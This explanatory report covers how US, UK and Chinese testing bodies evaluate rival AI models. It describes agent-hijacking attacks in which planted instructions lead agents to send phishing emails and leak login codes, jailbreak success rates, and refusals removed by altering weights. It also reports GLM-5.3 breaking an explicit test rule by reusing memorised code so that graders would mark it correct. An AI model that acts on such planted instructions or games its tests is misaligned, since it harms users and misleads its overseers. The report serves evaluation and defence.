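# How AI laboratories in rival states can find, share and verify each other's safety failures

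## What is a safety failure, and how can a laboratory find one in a rival's model?

Laboratories and government bodies in the United States, China and Britain test AI models that their rivals built. Most are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, write code and, increasingly, carry out tasks for a user. The testers look for failures that the maker missed or did not report, and they publish some of what they find. Publishing a failure can lead the maker to fix it, but it can also help an attacker or give one government an argument against a rival country's products.

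A safety failure is behaviour of an AI system that its developer meant to prevent and that could cause harm, such as giving dangerous help, obeying an intruder or deceiving its users. Behaviour that the developer intended is therefore a policy, not a safety failure, even if critics object to it strongly. For example, a Chinese chatbot that changes the subject when someone asks about Tiananmen Square is probably doing what its maker wanted. Rivals often disagree about whether a particular behaviour is a policy or a safety failure.

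### The basic terms

Suppose a company trains its cooking assistant never to describe a dish as nut-free when it contains nuts. If the assistant tells someone with a nut allergy that a walnut cake is fine, that is a safety failure. Red-teaming means looking for a system's weaknesses by deliberately trying to make it fail. An employee might spend an afternoon asking the assistant about walnut cake in French, or with the ingredients misspelled. An evaluation is a repeatable test of what a model can do or how it behaves. One example is a fixed list of 200 recipes, half of them with nuts, that anyone can give to the next version of the assistant and score in the same way.

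A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. For example, if a company's assistant refuses to reveal the secret recipe for a sauce, but prints it when a user asks for an allergy checklist of every ingredient in the sauce, the checklist request is a jailbreak.

Agent hijacking concerns AI agents, which act over several steps with tools such as a web browser or a mailbox. The attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, so that the agent serves the attacker instead of its user. Imagine a recipe page with a line telling any visiting assistant to add ten jars of mustard to the basket, and an agent that duly buys the mustard. The weakness has a plain technical cause, which CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes: current agents generally receive their trusted instructions and the outside data as one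 combined input, with no clear separation between them. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's AI testing body.)

The attack success rate is the share of test attempts in which the attack works. If the mustard line succeeds on 5 of 20 shopping trips, the rate is 25%.

This figure depends on the attacker as much as on the model, as the same CAISI experiments, first published in January 2025, show. The testers used AgentDojo, a public test framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and a chat workspace. They ran it on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic. The strongest attack already in the framework succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, then used some of the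 office tasks to develop new attacks for this model and tested them on tasks they had held back. The new attacks succeeded 81% of the time against the same unchanged model.

The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. On a set of five malicious tasks, it averaged 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt were an independent draw at 57%, 25 attempts would almost always succeed, so the 80% figure suggests that attacks on some tasks failed nearly every time. The average also combines tasks of very different severity, from sending an innocuous email to a stranger to stealing a user's five largest files and demanding a ransom. Two attack success rates are therefore comparable only if the attackers had similar tools, similar targets and the same number of attempts, which is rarely true of figures from different laboratories.

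### Who does the testing

CAISI is part of NIST, the standards agency within the US Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its new official name, adopted in 2026, though most of its published work carries the old one. The same page lists its tasks, which include evaluating "U.S. and adversary" systems, looking for backdoors in foreign systems, and helping to secure American dominance of international standards. The body that grades Chinese models therefore has a declared interest in how American models perform. This is a good reason to want its full methods, though it doesn't make its measurements wrong.

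CAISI, the US centre for AI safety, is also small. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026). *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall resigned in July after three months as director, and that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

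UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to AISI, it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously Chief AI Officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it a further £120 million in October. A Chinese developer who reads a UK AISI report will probably notice Beaumont's GCHQ background before the report's statistics.

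The most prominent Chinese tester is the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that publishes risk evaluations of Chinese and American models. The German think tank MERICS profiled it in January 2025, when its head was Zhou Bowen, formerly of IBM and the retailer JD.com. MERICS placed state-backed laboratories like it among China's frontrunners in both developing and governing advanced AI. The laboratory is an odd counterpart for CAISI and UK AISI, which don't build frontier models, because it is closer to a competing developer that also tests models.

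Private firms and universities do much of the rest. The firms usually have something to sell. Cisco, whose test of a DeepSeek model is described at the end of this section, sells a product for protecting AI applications, and it recommends in its write-up that companies buy such protection from third parties. University groups have less of a commercial motive. The work can be very cheap. Cisco and its partners at the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 on their test.

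### Three kinds of access

What a tester can find depends on their access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the "weights", the numbers that determine how the model responds), then run the model and alter it. A tester who holds the weights can repeat a test on the same version years later. They can also examine the model's internal computations, or retrain it to see how easily its refusals can be removed. The developer does not see any of this work. The main cost is hardware, since the largest models need racks of specialised chips.

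Developers who release a model's weights usually still keep the training data, the way they prepared it and the training code private, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out. A tester can therefore establish that a failure exists without learning where it came from. The download also lacks any filters that the developer runs around the model in its own app, so a failure in the weights may never reach users of that app. It does reach everyone who installs the model themselves, which is a lot of people if the model is popular.

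API access means using a model over the internet, on the developer's servers and terms, without seeing its parameters. The tester needs no special hardware and tests the same product that customers use, including its filters. But they can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter, and they have to trust that the developer hasn't changed the model between tests while keeping its name. The developer can also log every query and close the account.

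Access that the developer grants can go further than either. It can cover models before their release, when flaws are easiest to repair. NIST announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, and UK AISI describes having privileged access to companies' development approaches as well as early access to their models. But the developer chooses what to show. AP noted that the large AI companies can limit what independent evaluation firms see and can dispense with their evaluations altogether. Rivals have little reason to invite each other in, so this is the least likely kind of access between them.

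### Why Chinese models are easier to test than American ones

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone, including CAISI, can download and test them without permission. The leading American models are closed, and their makers do not officially offer them in China. Chinese researchers and companies still use them through overseas proxies, which the Chinese authorities implicitly tolerate, according to MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*. By July 2026, however, the authorities had told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws.

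*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the quality of the access that intermediaries sell. It studies "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in places where the makers don't sell it. It identifies 17 of them and finds them in the code behind 187 academic papers. Most of those papers' authors work in places such as China where access is restricted, and more than 60% of the papers had passed peer review. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had shut down by the time of writing.

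The researchers then bought access from three popular services and compared the answers with those from the official APIs. On a medical exam benchmark, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. They also used fingerprinting, which sends chosen questions to a model and compares the style of its answers with that of known models. Of 24 reseller endpoints, 11 failed this check and another 3 deviated substantially from the official model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that fingerprinting is probabilistic and that three services can't represent the whole market. They also can't show that any operator meant to deceive. Still, a paper that reports a failure in "GPT-5" may be describing another model if the testing was done through a reseller.

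The direction of the error is unpredictable, which is worse for safety research than a constant bias. Compared with the official model, some resold endpoints gave answers that scored as less harmful, and others gave answers that scored as nearly twice as harmful. A Chinese tester who relies on a reseller might therefore miss a real weakness in an American model, or publish one that its maker truthfully says it cannot reproduce. Even a skilled tester cannot fix this without access to the official endpoint. At a minimum, a paper of this kind has to state how its authors accessed the model.

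### Is China closing its own models?

The asymmetry would shrink if Beijing stopped its companies from releasing weights, which began to look possible in 2026. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of controlled exports. Under the draft, exporting a model's core technology would require a licence if the model took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten on any of several measures. By ChinaTalk's count, as of 20 October no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold, and the largest training run had used roughly a fifth of that amount, but four models had passed the parameter threshold.

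As drafted, the proposed catalogue changes would not ban open release. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quote the commerce ministry as saying that open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences and that the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain or access through APIs, apps and websites. Exporters already have to register under an interim rule, whose exact scope was still unsettled in late November, according to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), which cited an account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The consultation closed on 15 November, and in early December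 Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the catalogue changes as a proposal.

What companies do may matter more than the text of the draft. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, November) reports that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot released new models with reduced ability to assist cyberattacks. In August, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) argued that Beijing wants both openness and control and had not yet decided how to balance them, which still looks right. MacCarthy's stronger claim in July, that China was moving toward requiring its most capable models to be closed, fits Alibaba's choice but is hard to reconcile with the automatic licences.

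If more companies follow Alibaba, foreign testers would lose access to the weights of new models. They would keep every model they have already downloaded and could still test new ones through the API, since the draft does not restrict online access. American and British testers would then have roughly the same access as any outside tester of a closed American model, which is still better than what a tester in China has now.

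### Why testing can look like copying

A second obstacle for anyone who tests through an API is that testing looks like distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs in order to copy its abilities. In both cases, someone sends the model a large number of varied questions by script and saves the answers. The developer can't tell from its server logs whether those answers are then used for training or for grading.

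A developer could mistake a safety test for an attempt to copy its model. A list of harmful requests alone might identify the sender as a tester, but a careful test also includes ordinary problems in science, mathematics and programming (the next part explains why), which someone copying the model's abilities would also want to ask. Repeating each question 25 times to measure how answers vary adds to the resemblance. If the tester uses a reseller, which passes on its customers' queries under its own credentials, the developer may see the tester's queries mixed with those of someone who really is copying the model.

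It is unclear how often developers have mistaken safety testing for model theft. But MacCarthy recounts that American authorities have accepted and amplified industry reports that Chinese developers steal AI models, which encourages suspicion. A developer that blocks a Chinese account sending 50,000 scripted questions has a defensible reason, whoever is behind the account. Testers who have the model's weights avoid this problem because they can run the model without the developer seeing their queries. Access by agreement also avoids it because the developer knows who is asking.

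### How a test runs

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, is a useful example of the procedure. It measured ability rather than safety, but the steps are the same.

The tester first specifies the exact version of the model, because a product name is rarely enough to identify it. DeepSeek's earlier R1, for example, had 671 billion parameters and came with much smaller distilled models of 1.5 to 70 billion, and a failure in one of these models need not occur in another. Many current models also have settings for how long they reason before answering, and CAISI tested V4 Pro at the maximum setting.

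The next check, which outsiders tend to skip, is to reproduce a result that the developer has already published. CAISI ran V4 on cloud-based chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, such as the maximum length of an answer and the degree of randomness. It then gave the model GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions on which DeepSeek had reported a score. V4 scored 90%, and CAISI reported that this reproduced DeepSeek's result. If the model had scored, say, 70%, the most likely explanation would have been a mistake in CAISI's set-up, perhaps cutting off answers before the model had finished, and that mistake could also have caused any "failure" CAISI found later.

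Matching a developer's published score is especially useful between rivals, because a criticised developer will first suggest that the other side ran its model badly. Developers often have no published figure for a safety test, so evaluators have to match a score for ability instead. But matching a score on a question-and-answer test such as GPQA is weak evidence that the tools around an agent work properly. It would not have revealed why CAISI's scores on one programming benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', which CAISI notes is probably due to differences in the instructions, the surrounding software and the computing budget.

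The tester then runs the tests. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which a Chinese model did badly. The set included two that DeepSeek could not have trained on, and the agents worked within fixed computing budgets. These choices affect the result. V4 looked about two months behind the American frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected and about eight months behind on CAISI's.

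Most safety test questions have no single right answer, so a person or program has to decide whether a reply counts as compliance. This is difficult because a model may agree to a harmful request and then produce something useless. Agents raise a different difficulty. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, told AP that a grader who checks only whether a flight was correctly booked will miss a serious mistake the agent made on the way.

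Last, the tester runs the same tests on other models, because they can't tell from one model's failure rate whether the weakness is specific to that model, common across its country's industry or common to current models in general. CAISI used two models from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

### A worked example: 50 out of 50

The best-known early test of a rival's model was of R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 is now long out of date, but at the time it matched much more expensive American models on many tasks. At the end of January, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that R1 had complied with all 50 harmful requests they tried, an attack success rate of 100%. They had drawn the requests at random from HarmBench, a public list of 400.

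The researchers took 50 harmful requests, used an automated algorithm to search for a jailbreak for each, and counted a success whenever the search found one. The 100% attack success rate is therefore the share of requests for which the search found a jailbreak, not the chance that a single jailbreak prompt works. Press reports simplified this method. *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025), for example, refers to 50 common jailbreak prompts rather than 50 harmful requests.

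How much can 50 successes out of 50 establish? Call the true success rate for requests of this kind *p*. If the requests are independent draws, the chance that all 50 succeed is *p*⁵⁰. For a true rate of 90%, this comes to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a rate that low is hard to believe. For 99% it is about 60%, so a model that resists one request in a hundred would still produce a perfect score more often than not. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would give the observed result less than 5% of the time. Solving *p*⁵⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* = 0.05^(1/50), or about 0.942. The test therefore puts the true rate above roughly 94%, with 95% confidence in that one-sided bound. (Because the 50 came from a fixed list of 400, one can be slightly more exact: no more than about 21 of the 400 requests could have held out.)

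That is a strong result from a small sample, but random sampling supports conclusions only about the list sampled, here HarmBench requests under this particular search algorithm. The result doesn't cover attacks in a long conversation, agent hijacking, or how R1 responded to people who asked directly for something harmful. A larger sample from the same list would tighten the 94% bound but wouldn't answer those questions. Even within the list, the bound holds only for the average. The 50 requests covered six of HarmBench's seven categories of harm, and if eight came from one category, success on all eight would support a bound of only about 69% for that category.

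Comparing R1 with other models reveals more than its 100% rate alone. Dyos reported that OpenAI's o1-preview complied with 26% of the requests, which is 13 out of 50. The sampling error is some 10 to 15 points either way, far too small to explain the gap to R1. But Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, complied with 96%, according to Futurism, which is 48 out of 50 and only two fewer than R1. If the two models were equally weak, both of those refusals would fall on Llama's side one time in four by chance alone, so the test gives no good reason to call the Chinese model worse than Meta's.

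Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have compromised R1's safety. The experiment couldn't test that, because it compared finished models that differed in many respects. If anything, Llama's score is evidence against the suggestion, because the same algorithm broke Llama almost every time, and Llama was released by an American company with a far larger budget.

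## What have American and British testers found in Chinese models?

Eight months after Cisco's test of R1, CAISI published a much larger evaluation of DeepSeek's models. It has since tested models from two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), once with UK AISI. Most of the numbers in these reports measure capability, such as whether a model can solve a mathematics problem, repair a program, or write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software). Neither a low capability score nor a high one is a safety failure, although weak refusals matter more in a model that is good at hacking.

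### DeepSeek, September 2025

CAISI used 19 benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models (R1, a revised version called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The best American model beat V3.1 on almost all of the 13 benchmarks that measured performance. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 74% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, while V3.1 solved 40%. The American models were only slightly ahead on science questions and mathematics (Cybernews, *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*).

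The two headline safety results both concern R1-0528, which CAISI considered the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. The first is that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

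Percentages for the other two models show the danger better than this ratio does. V3.1 agents sent phishing emails in 48% of cases, compared with none for GPT-5, according to Cybernews. R1 tried to pass on two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models, Ticong reported. If that 4% fell to 2%, the ratio would double, but R1 would be as easy to hijack as before.

The second result is that R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The 94% figure doesn't cover requests made without a jailbreak or requests with a harmless-looking pretext. Ticong gives ranges of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models, so the gap is about as large with either set of figures. In one respect CAISI's result is worse for DeepSeek than Cisco's 100%,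 because CAISI's testers used a technique already in circulation and didn't have to search for a new jailbreak for each request.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The absolute rates were fairly low, at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for V3.1, against 2 to 3% for the American models, according to Ticong. CAISI lists this among the models' "shortcomings", but Chinese law probably requires much of it, which would make that part a policy rather than a safety failure.

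### Political words and insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) reports a finding that is harder to explain as policy. The American security company asked R1 to write programs and varied one sentence in the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's request. The sentence told R1 whom it was coding for. Some versions mentioned a bank or a hospital, and others mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. None of these details was relevant to the programming.

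When the prompt included no such details, 19% of R1's programs had serious security flaws, not far above the 16% for one Western open-weight model, according to Lawfare. The share rose to 27.2% when the prompt described the task as coding for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is about 8 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate.

CrowdStrike gave each model 50 coding tasks under 121 versions of the prompt, and repeated each combination five times. That makes 30,250 answers per model but only 250 per version, so the sampling error on the 27.2% is about 5.5 points either way, even if one treats repeated answers to the same task as independent. With 120 versions to compare against the baseline, about six would pass the usual 5% significance test by luck, and CrowdStrike mentions no correction for this. Luck is still an unlikely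 explanation, because the versions that stood out concerned Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, the subjects one would have predicted.

CrowdStrike used another language model to grade the programs. In a sample of 85 that a person also graded, the grader correctly judged whether the code was vulnerable 91% of the time. Errors at that rate don't undermine the finding if they are equally common across all versions of the prompt, because random mistakes tend to make a real difference look smaller.

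R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while the Western models almost never refused. CrowdStrike had the weights and could read R1's reasoning. In some of these cases, R1 planned the program in detail and then refused in one sentence. Since no outside filter was running, R1 must have learned the refusal in training.

The refusals look like a policy, but the insecure code seems to be a safety failure, because DeepSeek had no obvious reason to want a bad program for a Tibetan factory. CrowdStrike thinks deliberate sabotage is unlikely. It suggests the cause may be "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on one narrow behaviour also changes unrelated ones. On this account, R1 learned to treat certain names as bad and then did bad work whenever they came up. CrowdStrike didn't test this explanation. Testing it would require DeepSeek's training data or an attempt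 to reproduce the effect in another model. The company also warns that models from other countries could have their own trigger words.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

CAISI's next two reports were mainly about capability. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month of its release, and called it the most capable Chinese model to date but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. But the gains in the report's table are uneven. K2 Thinking matched V3.1 on Cybench, at 40%, but scored 50.5% against V3.1's 36.7% on CVE-Bench, another hacking benchmark. It beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93.1% to 91.8%.

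The same report includes a censorship test in four languages. K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An evaluator who tested only in English would have concluded that the model was nearly uncensored. CAISI had added questions to the test since September, so these percentages can't be compared with those for V3.1.

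The DeepSeek V4 Pro report of May 2026 is the source of the often repeated claim that Chinese models are eight months behind. CAISI arrived at the number with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

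pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, and puts abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so if V4 has an even chance at some task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. The lag is about eight months because V4's ability was closest to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that much earlier.

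The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, which is a poor fit for V4. V4 scored 97% on an olympiad-style mathematics test, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 92%. On PortBench, which tests rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI gives five subject areas equal weight, so the eight-month lag is an average across areas where V4 is level and areas where it is well behind.

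UK AISI tested only hacking and found a smaller gap. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models on 70 short tasks. V4 Pro performed like a model released five months earlier, and GLM-5.2 like models released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 was closer to seven months behind, but AISI trusts this figure less because it comes from fewer tests. Most open-weight models of 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

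AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the strongest closed models, before similar abilities reach everyone without the same safeguards. V4 Pro refused tasks only occasionally, and AISI got past those refusals with a few repeat attempts. The model would also be cheap to misuse. A full run of one simulated attack cost an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models.

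### GLM-5.2, the most thorough safety test

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) separates capability, resistance to hijacking, and refusals more clearly than the DeepSeek report did. Z.ai released the model in June 2026, and CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at that point. Its hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6, consistent with AISI's result on short tasks.

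The hijacking test, HijackEval, hides attacks in the emails, calendar entries and documents of a simulated office where the agent works. CAISI began with 31 publicly available attacks. For each model, and each combination of attacker's goal and hiding place, it picked the most effective attack on one set of scenarios and then measured that attack's success rate on another set, so that a lucky result in the first round would not inflate the rate. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, was never hijacked. DeepSeek's models had proved easy to hijack nine months earlier, so this result suggests that the weakness was limited to particular models and not shared by the whole Chinese industry.

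Published attacks are a weak test, though, as CAISI's earlier work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had shown, so CAISI also had an automated system devise attacks specifically for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted for more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models. This test covered only one attacker's goal and one hiding place, with five runs, so the ranking could easily change with a different goal.

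Whether GLM-5.2 refused to help with hacking depended on how CAISI asked. CAISI wrote 30 requests for hacking help that stated a malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and a jailbreak often made its answers less detailed. But CAISI also gave it ten exploit-writing tasks of up to 300 messages each, with no malicious purpose stated, and it never refused. The second result is more worrying, because attackers have little reason to state their purpose. It is also harder to call a failure, because people who defend software write exploits too, to prove that a flaw is real.

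GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models but many more than the American ones. CAISI graded whether the model complied and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed but useless answer counts against a model as much as a dangerous one. CAISI adds that all these results are a lower bound on misuse, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals.

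### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were out

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They didn't state whether Moonshot cooperated. With no weights to download, they presumably used the model on someone else's servers, and they explained that K3's "hosting setup" had limited them to a selection of hacking tests. This is consistent with either ordinary API access or a private arrangement with Moonshot. Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

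The first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. A model earns credit for each stage of an attack it reaches. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the last stage, in which the attacker can run any code. The best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

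Small differences on ExploitBench deserve some caution. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, finished two weeks earlier, gave it 21.4% with an error of 0.9 points, while the joint report gives it 24%. A change in set-up seems the most likely cause. The gap between 32% and 76% is far too large for such a change to matter, but K3 leads GLM-5.2 by only eight points.

For the second test the institutes used "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. K3 can therefore complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to show reliably how often, since one success is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to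 about 45%. The simulated company had no defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

The institutes found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. They didn't test jailbreaks, hijacking or biology, so their assessment can't show whether K3 is safe overall.

### GLM-5.3 and misbehaviour during tests

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the next Chinese model to attract this attention, and Z.ai raised the concern itself. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Z.ai said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety testing.

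Anthropic then tested its rival's model, GLM-5.3. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. The difference is well within chance. Anthropic also weakened the model's refusals by altering its weights, and the altered version still performed most normal tasks. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits commercially if customers distrust open ones, so independent results are valuable. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as able as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That supports the claim of a large jump, though not the comparison with Mythos Preview.

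NIST has apparently made a newer assessment of its own. In a November report written with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says NIST identified Z.ai's newest model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Without the scores and test set-up, outsiders can't assess that ranking as they can the July reports.

The security company Irregular also ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The model refused none of them and completed three at least once. In a separate test, Irregular asked it to find flaws that the testers had planted in well-known public software. Remembering the original code had helped the model in about 80% of the successful runs examined. The rules did not initially forbid this, but after Irregular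 explicitly forbade it, GLM-5.3 still repeatedly wrote out the remembered code and used it to reach the right answer.

This is plainly a safety failure, because the model broke an instruction and a grader who checked only the answers would have marked it correct. It also casts doubt on capability scores, since some apparent skill at finding flaws may be memory. Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code, so the memory problem is not unique to Z.ai.

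### Objections to CAISI's comparisons

Critics of CAISI have questioned its motives more than its calculations. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says the centre probably has a political agenda, and contrasts the widening gap CAISI shows with an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, in which the gap stays roughly constant. The two can be reconciled. CAISI's own text says the American lead is generally about eight months. That lag is constant in months, but it becomes a growing gap in points if models improve faster each year.

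The suspicion of politics is still reasonable. CAISI published the DeepSeek evaluation with a statement from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. Even if each test is fair, such an assignment will produce a longer public list of Chinese failures than American ones.

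CAISI's cost comparisons are the clearest case of its choices shaping a headline. In 2025 it announced that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. As Cybernews noted, this rested on comparing V3.1 with GPT-5-mini alone. CAISI said it chose GPT-5-mini because the two performed at a similar level. That is a sensible criterion, but it showed only that one small American model was cheaper, while CAISI announced that DeepSeek lags behind American models in cost. For V4 Pro in 2026, CAISI published its rule for choosing the American model. It excluded models that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per unit of text, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also published GLM-5.2's perfect score against public hijacking attacks. It would not have published these results if it simply wanted to make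 Chinese models look bad.

Private benchmarks are a more serious problem for the safety results than for the capability results. CAISI has good reason to keep some tests secret, because developers can train on published questions, deliberately or not. For capability it also uses public tests, and an outsider can rerun ExploitBench to check whether K3 scores about 32%. But HijackEval and both sets of harmful requests are private, so Z.ai can read a description of them but can't check the items. CAISI's safeguards against its own errors, such as committing to its benchmarks in advance and reproducing the developer's published scores, don't help here, because Z.ai published no safety scores to reproduce. Outsiders also can't repeat the American half of the joint assessment of K3, because the assessment doesn't name the models used for comparison, as *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in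 cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) points out.

The strongest objection to CAISI's comparison is that it treated filters inconsistently, as an appendix to the GLM-5.2 report shows. When CAISI measured capabilities, it switched off the filters that American companies run around their models, so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores. When it measured hijacking and refusals, it left those filters on. It ran the Chinese models without added filters both times. Each choice is defensible. Switching the filters off shows a model's full ability, and leaving them on matches what customers get. People who host GLM-5.2 themselves do get it without added filters. But the American models' capability and safety scores come from different configurations, and the public can't use the one without filters. It's also impossible to tell how much of the safety gap is due to better-trained models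 and how much to the filters. CAISI acknowledges that tests through Z.ai's own API might have given different results, especially on safety, but it didn't run them.

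## What have Chinese testers found in American models?

The main Chinese reports test American and Chinese models together and score them on one scale, whereas CAISI singles out Chinese models. American models appear at both ends of the scale. Many of the results, like those in CAISI's reports, measure ability rather than safety.

### Green, yellow and red

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models available by July 2025. Nine are American, from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report examines seven areas of risk: hacking, biology and chemistry, persuasion, deception, AI research that escapes human control, self-replication, and collusion between agents.

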